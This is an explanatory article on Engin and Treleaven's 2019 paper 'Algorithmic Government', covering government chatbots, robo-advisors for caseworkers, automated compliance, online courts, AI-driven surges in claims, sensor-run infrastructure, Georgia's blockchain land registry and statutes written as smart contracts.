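# "Algorithmic Government" (2019) by Zeynep Engin and Philip Treleaven

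## What the paper is and how it divides up government

Algorithmic government is the use of algorithms to carry out or support the work of public bodies. Before the term existed, tax agencies had spent decades trying to automate their rule-based work, with varying success. From the 1990s, governments put forms, payments and records online under the label of e-government. Sensor networks later let some authorities continuously monitor traffic or energy use. By the late 2010s, machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past examples, had made it possible to automate decisions that used to need an official's judgement.

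*Algorithmic Government* (Engin and Treleaven, 2019) reviews how governments were using data science technologies. *The Computer Journal* published the paper in volume 62, issue 3, pages 448 to 460, dated 4 March 2019. The subtitle, *Automating Public Services and Supporting Civil Servants in using Data Science Technologies*, distinguishes services that run with less staff involvement from software that helps officials do their jobs.

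"Algorithmic Government" is a review, not an experiment or an evaluation, and its stated goal is to persuade computer scientists to engage with government and build systems for it. That goal shapes the abstract, on which this account largely relies. The abstract describes the technologies as "poised to revolutionize government" and government as potentially both their major "client" and their "public champion". It mentions no costs or failures. It is also unclear about how much of this already existed, since it introduces the systems as "potential" and then promises an overview of automation that governments worldwide are deploying. The same list includes chatbots and statutes that run as computer programs, which were at very different stages of development in 2019.

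Zeynep Engin and Philip Treleaven both worked at University College London (UCL). Treleaven, a computer scientist, founded UCL's Financial Computing Research Group, whose team built an early system for detecting insider dealing on the London Stock Exchange, and later worked with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on automating regulation. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* by Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025) lists Engin's affiliations as UCL and Data for Policy, an organisation whose 2017 conference in London had the theme "Government by Algorithm?" The paper's term for software that advises civil servants, "robo-advisor", reflects Treleaven's background in finance, as it was first used for automated investment advice.

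### The technologies and the market for them

Engin and Treleaven group four families of technology under the name "data science technologies". Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that normally call for human judgement, such as understanding a question or sorting applications by urgency. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects with sensors that send data over a network, such as water pipes that transmit pressure readings. The third family, big data with behavioural and predictive analytics, covers methods that find patterns in very large collections of records and use them to estimate what people or machines will do next. The fourth is blockchain, or distributed ledger, a record copied across many computers. Each new block of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match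 and others can detect the change. Some blockchains also hold smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when their conditions are met.

Data science usually means the analysis of data, so applying the label to pipes with sensors and tamper-evident ledgers stretches it considerably. The grouping makes more sense as a chain of tasks, though few public services need the whole chain. Sensors gather data, analytics and AI interpret them, and a ledger stores the result and can trigger an action.

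In the abstract, Engin and Treleaven expect the four families to create a new generation of "GovTech" start-ups. The word had no settled meaning at the time. In *Thinking about GovTech* (2019), a guide for policymakers from the Bennett Institute at Cambridge, Filer collected definitions as loose as technology with government as the intended customer or user, and warned that vagueness could put off investors and citizens. Filer's narrower working definition is an emerging "innovation ecosystem" in which start-ups and innovative small and medium-sized firms supply technology to public sector clients, with efficiency and accountability as its priorities. The guide divides the field into administration, digital infrastructure, service provision, participation and regulation.

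Small firms were appealing largely because of the record of large suppliers. In 2018, according to figures Filer cites, ten suppliers received 42 per cent of UK government spending on IT systems and services. In the United States, the contractor CGI Group reportedly received $292 million for HealthCare.gov, the website for buying health insurance under the 2010 reform. Officials expected millions of people to enrol within weeks, but only 26,794 had done so after a month. Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which IBM delivered, left some public employees without pay for months and overpaid others. Given this record, inviting computer scientists to start companies and sell to the state looked less eccentric than it might have a decade earlier.

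The market figure of $400 billion a year deserves more caution, because Filer takes it from a 2016 article on the website of a GovTech investment fund, which had an obvious interest in making the market look large. The definition of GovTech has also changed since then. The OECD's *Enabling Digital Innovation in Government* treats it as a way of working together, and includes academics and inventive civil servants as well as start-ups.

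### A taxonomy of services

Engin and Treleaven organise their survey by a "simple taxonomy of government services". The abstract lists seven kinds of system but does not name the taxonomy's categories. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells names four of them in a short review of the full 2019 article, on the blog page *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*. They are Support Civil Servants, National Public Records, National Physical Infrastructure, and Statutes and Compliance. The table sets the seven systems against these four categories. The pairing in the last column is an inference from the names, not Engin and Treleaven's own.

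| System in the abstract | Technology the abstract specifies | Probable category |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and intelligent assistants for the public | None beyond the assistant itself | None of the four |
| Robo-advisors for civil servants | None beyond the advisor itself | Support Civil Servants |
| Real-time management of national infrastructure | IoT and blockchain | National Physical Infrastructure |
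| Automated compliance and regulation | None | Statutes and Compliance |
| Secure public records | Blockchain ledgers | National Public Records |
| Online courts and dispute resolution | None | None of the four, clearly |
| Laws and statutes as code | Blockchain smart contracts | Statutes and Compliance |

The two remaining systems both deal directly with the public, so the taxonomy probably has at least one more category, for services to citizens.

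The abstract gives no reason for sorting by service, but the list shows one advantage. Blockchain appears in three of the seven entries and is used differently in each. A survey with one chapter per technology would have split the running of a power grid across two chapters and put land records and executable statutes together in one. Sorting by service also suits the intended readers, since a computer scientist already knows what a distributed ledger is but needs to learn what a government might want one for. The drawback is that the categories give little information about how a system works or how much it decides. A robo-advisor that looks up a regulation for a caseworker and one that recommends refusing a claim would both count as support for civil servants.

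Sanchez-Graells found the taxonomy thought-provoking and the overview "very useful", but also somewhat inaccurate and incomplete. He objected that "government" is an odd heading for statutes to a lawyer, presumably because in most constitutions a legislature makes the statutes and the government carries them out. Lawyers see the two as separate institutions that exist partly to restrain each other, though a computer scientist may see a single system with rules as its input. He also thought the treatment of legal technology too narrow, since it concentrates on online dispute resolution, a relatively small part of how automation could change legal practice.

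The other complaint is about procurement, the process by which public bodies buy goods and services. Sanchez-Graells allowed that parts of it could go under support for civil servants or under public records, but the transactions and the dealings with contractors have no obvious place. The gap is awkward for this paper because its case to computer scientists depends on government becoming the major client for their products, and government buys through procurement. Filer, writing in the same year, made a separate recommendation about the barriers to government purchasing. Sanchez-Graells advised readers to treat the paper as a collection of examples and not as a closed scheme. That seems right, and Engin and Treleaven's own word "simple" suggests that they did not intend much more.

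### Whether government matters most

The abstract's boldest claim is that the "smartification" of public services and national infrastructure will have a much more significant impact than the same change in any other sector, because of government's function and its importance to every institution and individual.

This reason is not enough to support the comparison. It is hard to dispute that government reaches everyone, since every person needs a legal identity and every company has to be registered, but electricity, telecommunications and banking also reach nearly everyone in a rich country. Impact also depends on how much automation changes each dealing with government and how many agencies adopt it.

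*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, estimates that UK central government handles about one billion citizen-facing transactions a year across around 400 services. Roughly 143 million of them, one in seven, are both complex and repetitive, the combination the study treats as the opportunity for AI. This is a large amount of work, even without local councils. But the count covers only one sector in one country. Supporting the 2019 paper's claim would require a similar count for banks or retailers, and a comparison of what automation changes in each.

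The reference to government's "function" supports the claim better than the reference to its reach. Taxpayers who dislike a tax authority's software cannot switch to another authority, as bank customers can switch banks. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, point out that the state holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of coercion, and that the public sector therefore faces higher demands of legitimacy than private firms do. A wrong decision by a public body can stop someone's income or take away their liberty, which is a reason to expect automation in government to have unusually serious effects on each person affected. Those effects could be bad as well as good, though the abstract mentions only transformation and support. The demands of legitimacy may also slow adoption, because an agency that has to justify its decisions in law cannot install a system just because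 it works most of the time.

Governments have in fact struggled with adoption. Filer saw slow government sales cycles and too few opportunities for pilots as threats to young GovTech firms. Six years later, according to Sanchez-Graells's summary, the UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported few examples of successful AI adoption at scale across government. It blamed problems including out-of-date systems, poor data and a lack of digital skills. The reason given in the abstract supports the more modest claim that where governments do automate, the consequences will reach people who have no alternative provider. It does not show that government will change more than any other sector.

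### Two contemporaries with other questions

Engin and Treleaven asked what computer scientists could build for government, while other scholars of the period were asking how such systems affect the people subject to them and the offices that run them.

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, set out the concept of algorithmic regulation in the journal *Regulation & Governance*, online in 2017 and in print in 2018. The term covers decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continuously collecting data from the environment they regulate and computing knowledge from it. Where necessary, these systems adjust their own operation, or prompt someone to adjust it, to reach a goal fixed in advance. Yeung divides this process into three stages with two options at each, which gives eight possible forms. The standard can be fixed or adaptive. Monitoring can be reactive, using records of what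 has happened, or pre-emptive, using predictions from inferred data. At the last stage, the system can execute a sanction automatically or recommend one to a person.

A traffic camera system that fines every driver above 70 miles an hour applies a fixed standard to recorded conduct and acts automatically. Another system might adjust its threshold to the traffic, predict which drivers are likely to speed and suggest to an officer whom to stop. It would differ from the first at every stage, yet a service taxonomy would class both as compliance. Yeung's scheme separates them by whether the rule was knowable beforehand, whether the state is acting on something the person did, and whether a human made the decision, all points on which a citizen might object.

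The two schemes overlap only partly. A statute written as a smart contract would normally combine a fixed standard with automatic execution, and "automated compliance" could take any of the eight forms. A ledger of land titles falls outside Yeung's concept because it stores information without steering anyone's behaviour. Algorithmic regulation also extends beyond the state, as when a private company manages its workers by algorithm. Yeung's article also collects concerns about legitimacy from legal critics and surveillance researchers, and later writers on the public sector have taken up these concerns. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, a chapter that applies the concept to government bodies, finds numerous deployments that ran counter to the values of liberal democracy, often unintentionally.

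In *Administration by Algorithm*, Veale and Brass (2019) consider the subject from the viewpoint of public administrators. Like Engin and Treleaven, both worked at UCL, but in the law faculty and in a department of science and public policy. Their chapter appeared in a book that Yeung edited with Martin Lodge. Governments had mostly analysed data to provide general evidence for policy, they write, but agencies were now using administrative records to build models that help make day-to-day operational decisions. Veale and Brass ask whether this is a smooth continuation of e-government or a fundamentally different challenge for public administration. The answer matters in practice because, if machine learning is only the next stage of putting services online, agencies should be able to more or less manage it with their existing routines for IT projects.

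Veale and Brass look for the answer at three levels: the macro level of national strategy and rights, the meso level of the organisations in between, and the "street level", where officials deal with the public. For example, if a model scores benefit claims for likely fraud, ministers may set rules for such models, an agency has to commission and check this one, and a caseworker with a queue of claimants decides whether to believe the score. Veale and Brass also map efforts to standardise machine learning. These efforts raise concerns about governments' skills, capacities and processes, and they expect the choices made there to have political consequences. Like Engin and Treleaven, they distinguish systems that automate a task from systems that assist the person doing it. However, Engin and Treleaven's abstract presents civil servants as people for software to support, and does not discuss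 whether they have the training or time to disagree with it.

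## Automated services for the public and advice for civil servants

The subtitle of "Algorithmic Government" (2019) mentions both automated services and support for civil servants, and a benefit claim shows how much the two designs differ. Suppose a woman who has lost her job applies online for help with her rent. She enters her income, her savings and the names of the people she lives with.

In an automated service, software does an official's job. For a benefit claim, it checks the claimant's earnings against tax records, applies eligibility rules written as code, calculates an award and sends out the decision. No official reads the claim unless there is an appeal. The process takes minutes and treats identical claims the same way. It goes wrong when a record is out of date or when the programmers did not foresee the claimant's circumstances, such as having a lodger who has stopped paying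 rent. A mistake in the code affects every similar claim.

When a caseworker handles the same claim with an advisory system, the software finds the passage on lodgers in the benefits manual, suggests asking for a bank statement and drafts the letter, but the caseworker decides. Bad advice harms the claimant only if the caseworker accepts it. This is a good safeguard only when the caseworker knows the rules and has time to check the advice. The claim still takes some of the caseworker's time, so the savings are smaller than with an automated service.

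In 2025, Engin, Treleaven and colleagues classified government's use of algorithms differently, by how decisions are divided between people and software. In government "through" algorithms, people keep the main say and software carries out defined tasks, as in automated tax processing, where nobody need look at an individual return. In government "by" algorithms, much of the decision-making passes to the software. This includes arrangements in which officials review recommendations instead of working out answers themselves. Government "with" algorithms is a partnership between people and software. By this reasoning, a caseworker who approves whatever the software suggests may have less authority than the people who wrote the rules for a fully automated claim, so the distinction in the 2019 paper's subtitle is a weak guide to who makes the decisions.

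### Chatbots for the public

A government chatbot answers typed or spoken questions, usually with a link to official guidance. The citizen then acts on the answer, perhaps by applying or deciding they don't need to. Engin and Treleaven list chatbots "for public engagement" in their abstract but name no particular deployment there. Around 2019, Singapore had more than 90 agency chatbots under the name Ask Jamie, according to GovTech Singapore's *'Ask Jamie' Virtual Assistant*, and was piloting automated call answering on one hotline. Latvia, Vienna and Bonn used chatbots to answer frequently asked questions.

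*Trends and challenges of e-government chatbots* (Cortés-Cediel, Segura-Tinoco and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 52 papers and found that most government chatbots helped people search for information, and that researchers had mainly tested prototypes in small studies. Designers typically wrote a list of expected questions with a fixed answer to each, and the software matched the user's words to the most similar question. Someone had therefore approved every answer in advance, and failures were usually obvious because the replies were irrelevant.

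A language model composes a new answer each time. Public bodies usually combine it with a search step, in which the program retrieves passages from official pages and instructs the model to answer only from them. One chatbot can then cover a whole government's guidance and handle unanticipated phrasing. But staff can check only a sample of the answers, and incorrect answers are just as fluent as correct ones.

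GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service officially launched in its mobile app in May 2026, works in this way. It draws on about 80,000 pages and runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the developers set six criteria for answers, including "groundedness", which requires an answer to follow the retrieved guidance strictly.

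The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. The chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average. It also withstood all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response. The figures for user opinion are less reliable because the app study analysed only 45 survey responses. In that survey, 73 per cent found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, which probably means 33 and 29 people.

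The Government Digital Service explains that many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a UK group concerned with tax for people on low incomes, suggests that such omissions can matter a good deal. The group tried a set of common tax questions in May 2026. The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest would not by itself require a tax return. When asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would arise, but left out the rule that generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they need not repay their winter fuel payment, although the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income. The answer then suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried reader might stop at the confident "No". LITRG found accuracy on tax below 90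 per cent, on a much smaller sample, and noted that the taxpayer remains responsible for any mistake.

More than 7,800 people tried the chatbot in the weeks after its unadvertised release in March 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users by mid-May (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so only one or two in a hundred had tried it. The government hopes to take pressure off helplines that receive more than 100,000 calls a day, but there is no evidence yet of that effect. In March 2026 the minister Ian Murray answered a parliamentary question about satisfaction, accuracy and call volumes in a GOV.UK assistant pilot with Anthropic by saying that the pilot was still running and that evaluation would follow (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

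The woman claiming help with her rent could ask GOV.UK Chat how the rules treat lodgers, but the chatbot will not advise on her case or submit her claim. America.gov, a US government portal that opened in September 2026 with Google as technology partner, answers questions from more than 29,000 official sources and accepts uploaded documents. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that it also provides only information for now, with applications and renewals planned from 2027. Both chatbots do some of the explaining that officials do, but they do not decide cases.

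### Robo-advisors for officials

A robo-advisor takes in the details of a case, or an official's question about it, searches the relevant rules and returns a recommendation or a draft. The official then decides what to do. The company Nava has built a similar chatbot for American caseworkers who help people get benefits such as Medicaid (health care) and SNAP (food assistance). It retrieves passages from vetted sources, explains the rules in plain language and cites the passage so that the caseworker can check it.

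Nava's evaluation included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles and a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, which measured how seeing AI-generated responses to hypothetical client questions affected their accuracy. Accuracy improved by an average of 40 per cent, and most in the hardest cases, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. But use of the chatbot tended to decline over time. Researchers showed caseworkers the responses in the trial, whereas in an office caseworkers have to decide to open the tool while a client waits. The trial therefore probably overstates the benefit in daily work unless managers keep supporting use of the chatbot, as the evaluation recommends.

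### How much official work there is to save

The Alan Turing Institute estimated the opportunity in March 2024, before the large British trials of AI assistants. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* based its figure of 143 million complex, repetitive transactions on a list of 377 central government services. The researchers found recorded volumes for 118 of these and estimated the rest from the type of service and the visits to its web page. Recorded figures account for 866 million of the 965 million transactions, so the estimates have little effect on the total. A single service, which checks whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million. The researchers then excluded services that only give information or that they could not classify. The remaining 201, in which an official has to decide something, account for the 143 million transactions.

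The researchers judged how far AI could automate each service by reading its public guidance and following the application process. From a standard international list, they picked the tasks staff would have to do, such as verifying information or filing documents. Each service's score is the share of its tasks that are routine. Services scoring at least 75 per cent counted as highly automatable, and they handle 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions. Saving one minute per transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year.

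That minute is an assumption. The score also gives every task equal weight, so a claim with eight tasks, six of them clerical, reaches the threshold even if one of the other two is the decision whether to pay. The researchers worked without the departments' help and had no measure of how much was already automated. Benefits ranked among the least automatable subjects, and an appeal against a visa decision among the least automatable services. The researchers looked separately at 20 services with less routine work and judged that 14 had medium potential for generative AI and one had high potential. The estimate certainly undercounts government's work, because it leaves out local councils, the health service and the work of maintaining existing benefit claims.

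Later trials have measured how much time AI tools save civil servants, though mostly in general office work. Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a language model to ordinary office programs to draft text and help with other routine tasks. The 20,000 officials who used it in 12 departments and agencies from September to December 2024 saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, gave it to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Its evaluation (DWP, 2026) combined two large surveys with econometric analysis and interviews. Users saved 19 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026), and 73 per cent thought the quality of their output had improved.

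The Department for Business and Trade's results were less encouraging. Its evaluation, quoted in Civil Service World's *Copilot*, found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence of improved productivity, and colleagues in the control group noticed no improvement either. Scheduling took around 35 minutes longer with Copilot, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, and nearly a third of staff said that presentations and code reviews needed more checking. An official who saves 20 minutes on drafting can lose them to checking the output or making a picture that nobody would have made without the tool.

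None of these trials directly tests the Turing estimate, because none timed a transaction from application to decision. DWP's trial focused on corporate staff in central offices, so it provides little evidence about the people who would handle the rent claim.

### Automated compliance and regulation

Automated compliance software compares the records a firm must report with rules written as code. It then produces a report or an alert for the regulator's staff or, in the most ambitious designs, acts by itself. The 2019 abstract mentions this only in a phrase, but Treleaven and Batrinca had already described the idea in *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), which took algorithmic trading as its model. In algorithmic trading, programs buy and sell without a person approving each trade.

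Treleaven and Batrinca began their case with the workload of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which used to monitor 25,000 large and medium-sized firms and then had to supervise another 21,000 small ones with essentially the same resources. They proposed that small firms' accounting systems should send data to the regulator in one standard format, and that software should scan social media for signs of financial abuse. An "intelligent regulatory advisor" would guide new firms through the regulator's handbook, whereas the robo-advisor in "Algorithmic Government" helps civil servants. The fullest version of the scheme would encode the regulations as smart contracts.

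One weak point is translating rules into code. Language models can now do some of this work, and the Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports experiments with American benefits policy. The models did better when the policy's logic was simple and the instructions were detailed, and the researchers concluded that people must review the output. The models therefore help least with complicated rules, which are the expensive ones to code by hand.

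Detection has a different problem, which is that the best threshold for flagging a case can change over time. Bhatt and Sharma (2026) studied this in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, using systems that look for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. Suppose such a system gives every payment a risk score and passes those above 0.8 to an investigator. The regulator picks 0.8 because, on past data, it best balances missed crimes against wasted investigations. As payment patterns change, the best threshold moves, and keeping the old one leads to more missed crimes or wasted investigations, even if the model still ranks payments reasonably well. Bhatt and Sharma tested systems on later data than they had learned from, as a regulator would have to use them, and found that good scores on fixed test data substantially overstated their value in practice, mainly because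 the decision rules were badly calibrated. A regulator could reduce the loss by resetting thresholds often, but staff would then have to spend some of the time the system was meant to save on monitoring it.

### Online courts and disputes

An online court or dispute service takes in a claim, the other side's reply and the evidence. For a small money claim, software can check that the form is complete, notify the defendant and track deadlines. An undisputed claim may end in an order to pay with little work, while a disputed one goes to a mediator or a judge. Such a system can fail a defendant who misses the notice or does not understand it, because the deadline still passes. The abstract's phrase "online judicial and dispute resolution systems" could cover software that handles this clerical work or software that replaces the judge, which would be a much bigger step.

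Recent evidence shows what can happen when only the public-facing part of a government service speeds up. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects cases in which officials or other credible sources attribute a surge in demand to AI, including the UK's online money claims and South Korea's electronic litigation system. In South Korea, language models help people with less legal knowledge to sue, and the authorities have introduced a service to verify that case numbers are legitimate.

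Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. The woman whose rent claim fails can now write an appeal in a few minutes, when she would once have needed a lawyer or a free weekend, but a judge still has to deal with it.

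### Automation on the citizen's side

Schmitz and colleagues call this kind of surge agentic flooding. They define it as an increase in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. "Agent" here includes ordinary consumer chatbots, since most can now search the web. In almost all the cases, the software only wrote text and a person did the rest. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own on a large scale.

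Their search covered 12 countries and produced 2,288 candidate services, from which they kept 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from an official or a reputable outside source linking the change to AI. Officials made the link in 58 cases. Requests became more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent.

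This makes it likely that flooding is happening in many places, but it does not measure how much of any increase AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Easier access can also raise demand without any AI, as in Boston, where an app for requesting city services led to 33 per cent more reports. Officials also recognise a machine-written letter more easily than a machine-completed form, which may partly explain why long texts are so prominent.

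Schmitz and colleagues consider the risk highest where a successful request is worth money and difficult paperwork once deterred people, as with court claims and tax returns. Governments had responded in just over half of the cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Fees and blocks work quickly, but they deter poorer and less confident applicants most. In 21 cases, governments introduced their own AI tools to help read the AI-assisted submissions.

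The 2019 abstract does not mention this. Every system in it belongs to government or serves government's purposes, and the public appears as the user of a state-provided chatbot. Treleaven had come closer in finance, where his 2017 article with Batrinca recommended standard compliance software for both reporting firms and regulators, with the data in an agreed format. Schmitz and colleagues recommend similar preparations for public services. Structured forms make it hard to submit a 4,000-page letter, and a verified digital identity lets an agency limit each person's requests without charging fees.

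## Sensors, ledgers and law written as code

Chatbots and advisory software work with questions and forms, but Engin and Treleaven also wanted to automate pipes, registers and statutes, using sensors and blockchain. The chain from sensors through analytics to a ledger is a reconstruction from the uses they mention. The abstract does not present the technologies as a stack, in which each layer relies on the ones below.

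Suppose a water company fits pressure sensors to its mains, and each sensor sends a reading every minute. Analytics software compares the readings with the usual pressure at that hour. If the pressure in one stretch stays low, the software sends an alert with an estimate of where the pipe is leaking. The company, its repair contractor and the regulator each hold a copy of a ledger that records the alert and the readings behind it. Once the pressure has been normal for 24 hours, a smart contract pays the contractor without anyone approving an invoice.

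The weakness of this arrangement is that the ledger and the smart contract rely on the sensor readings and cannot check the pipe itself. If the contractor shuts a valve just upstream of the leak, the pressure at the sensor recovers and the contract releases the payment, even though the houses beyond the valve have no water. The ledger preserves the readings accurately, but they are misleading. An engineer approving the invoice might have phoned one of the houses to check the supply.

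### Running infrastructure in real time

Real-time management works as a feedback loop. At a road junction, detectors count the waiting cars, software lengthens the green light for the longest queue, and the next count shows whether that helped. In their 2025 paper on the Algorithmic State Architecture, Engin and colleagues describe the main parts of such a system in Singapore, including a Smart Nation Sensor Platform that connects sensors with urban infrastructure and traffic algorithms that adjust signal timing to current conditions. They give no figures for journey times or breakdowns, so the example shows that a government can deploy the technology but not how much drivers benefit.

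"Algorithmic Government" does not mention a blockchain in its description of Singapore, and it is hard to see what one would add to the traffic signals. The computers that keep a ledger have to agree on each new entry, which takes time. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes. Private ledgers are much faster, but a city that runs its own traffic lights doesn't need to share a ledger with anyone, so an ordinary database would do.

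Electricity is a better candidate. Households that sell solar power to their neighbours have money at stake, as do the network company and the retailers, and they may not want any one party to keep the accounts. A shared ledger could record the meter readings, and smart contracts could settle the bills at the end of each day. Other software would handle the split-second balancing of the grid. Someone who tampers with a meter would still get a false reading into the ledger.

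Sensors also fail, and every connected device gives an attacker another way in. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency uses a "zero-trust" design, which keeps verifying devices and users even once they are inside the network. Engin and colleagues consider it critical that any automated process can be handed over easily to a human operator in unusual circumstances. Traffic lights would probably fall back on fixed timings until somebody could look at the problem.

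### Public records and Georgia's land registry

Buyers and banks rely on a land register to find out who owns a property, so an official who can alter it unnoticed can give away someone's house. Hashing is one modest way blockchain can help. The registry keeps its ordinary database and puts only a hash of each record, a short mathematical fingerprint, on a blockchain. Tokenisation is more ambitious, because an entry on the blockchain represents the property itself. The owner transfers it with a private key, a secret number used to sign the transfer.

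Georgia began with hashing, in a pilot that its National Agency of Public Registry started with private partners in April 2016, according to the news agency Trend. The pilot left the existing registry in place and added a private blockchain for security, with hashes also going to Bitcoin's public blockchain. *Harnessing Blockchain to Facilitate Digital Transformation* (Ahma and Al-Saleh, 2021) describes the agency as still storing its data centrally and writing hashes to a blockchain. Ahma and Al-Saleh were both lawyers at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which was advising the Georgian Ministry of Justice on further uses.

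Suppose an official checks Nino's documents and records her as the owner of a plot. Software computes the hash of that record and writes it to the blockchain with the time. A year later, a corrupt employee replaces Nino's name with Giorgi's in the central database. Anyone who recomputes the hash gets a different result from the one on the blockchain. The employee cannot easily fix the mismatch, because other computers hold copies of the old hash.

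Ahma and Al-Saleh write that hashing ensures the central data "cannot be manipulated", which is too strong. The employee did manipulate the data, and the hash only reveals the change to someone who checks. No one can recover the lost record from its hash, so the registry or Nino needs a copy of the original. And if an employee registers a forged sale through the normal procedure, the false record will have a valid hash.

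The same thing happens when the first entry is wrong. Eurasianet, a news site covering the region, reported that many Georgian land records were spotty after the Soviet collapse and the corruption of the early independence years. Conflicting claims were not unusual on the Black Sea coast. If two families claim a field and the registry records the wrong family as its owner, the blockchain preserves that error.

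Surveyors have done more to address this problem than cryptographers have. Under a land registration reform that began in 2022, the state paid for surveyors' work. By 1 December 2025 they had covered 2,094,707 parcels, and 1,469,581 citizens had become landowners, according to the National Agency of Public Registry's *The systematic land registration reform was completed on January 1, 2026* (2025). The share of land with surveyed boundaries on record passed 95 per cent.

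Under hashing, Nino's title does not depend on a key, so losing one is harmless. Under tokenisation, losing her key could leave her unable to sell her own house, and a thief who copied it could sell the house without her consent. The registry could keep the power to issue a replacement token, but owners would then depend again on the honesty of its staff, which the blockchain was meant to make less important.

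Court orders raise the same difficulty. If a judge rules that a sale was fraudulent, a registry that uses hashing corrects its database and publishes a new hash, and the old hash remains as evidence of the register's earlier contents. If the registry uses tokens, someone needs the power to move property without the holder's key. Ahma and Al-Saleh also warn that a record nobody can alter may conflict with privacy laws that give people a right to have personal data corrected or deleted. They list Georgia's register of debtors among the possible uses of blockchain, and the conflict could be sharp there because a person who has paid a debt may want the entry deleted.

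Blockchain also arrived too late to explain most of Georgia's success against corruption. The anti-corruption centre U4 pointed out in 2022 that Georgians had stopped needing bribes to register land well before 2016, after earlier public service reforms. The pilot may have made a clean registry somewhat harder to corrupt again, but it gives little evidence of what blockchain would do where officials still sell titles.

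Georgia's plans have since become more ambitious. According to the National Agency of Public Registry's *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025), the Ministry of Justice signed a memorandum with the blockchain platform Hedera, and a joint working group is studying how to transfer registry data to a blockchain. Trend reported that tokenising real estate was among the ideas under consideration. The agency's *The Deputy Minister of Justice presented an innovative vision* (2026) reports that a deputy minister presented the agency's research on the subject at a World Bank conference. The agency did not announce a working token system in either case, or mention whether the hashing from 2016 continues.

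"Smart Contract by NAPR", which the agency introduced in 2024, lets people buy and sell property remotely, with automated checks and secure payment. Jashiashvili and Grigolia, in *Groundbreaking Smart Contracts in Land Registration*, present it as a fully digital way to complete a sale, and list AI, digital cadastre and e-governance as keywords. The service's name is confusing because it is unclear whether it uses a blockchain. A remote sale does not need one, since a trusted registry can update its own database when the money arrives.

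### Statutes as smart contracts

The most radical proposal in the 2019 abstract is to encode laws and statutes as blockchain smart contracts. Engin and Treleaven give no example there of a statute that already runs this way, so this section uses an invented one.

Suppose a council offers a £300 heating grant to anyone whose taxable income last year was £20,000 or less and who has lived in the district for the past 12 months. Absences on reasonable grounds do not count against the applicant. The main rule takes one line of code: if income is at most 20,000 and months of residence are at least 12, pay 300. Ana, with £19,400 and 14 months, gets the grant at once. Ben, with £20,001, gets nothing, and an official applying the text would have to refuse him too.

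Clara earns £15,000 and has lived in the district for years, but she spent three months of the last 12 in another town nursing her father. Whether she qualifies depends on whether she had reasonable grounds for being away. The programmer could write a list of acceptable reasons, such as illness or caring for a relative. Clara would then qualify, but somebody whose house had flooded would not, unless the programmer had thought of floods. Leaving out the exception would change the law. The programmer could also make the program pause until an official enters a decision. That would be faithful to the statute, but the smart contract would then depend on an official in exactly the cases that take up officials' time.

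Even the numerical conditions involve some interpretation. The tax authority's income figure may be provisional, and Ana may divide her week between two homes. Someone has to choose which record to use, and that choice can decide a case as much as the £20,000 limit does.

There is still a good case for coding the simple part. Like any automated service, the code would treat cases consistently, and the council could pay people like Ana without asking them to apply. Writing the code also forces drafters to notice what the rule leaves unclear, such as whether a month means 30 days. Hassan and De Filippi, in *The Expansion of Algorithmic Governance* (2017), add that code can enforce a rule in advance by making it hard to break, whereas ordinary law relies on courts and police after a breach. A smart contract goes further because the network executes it whatever the parties want. If the council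 had locked the money into the contract, a mayor short of cash could not quietly stop the grants.

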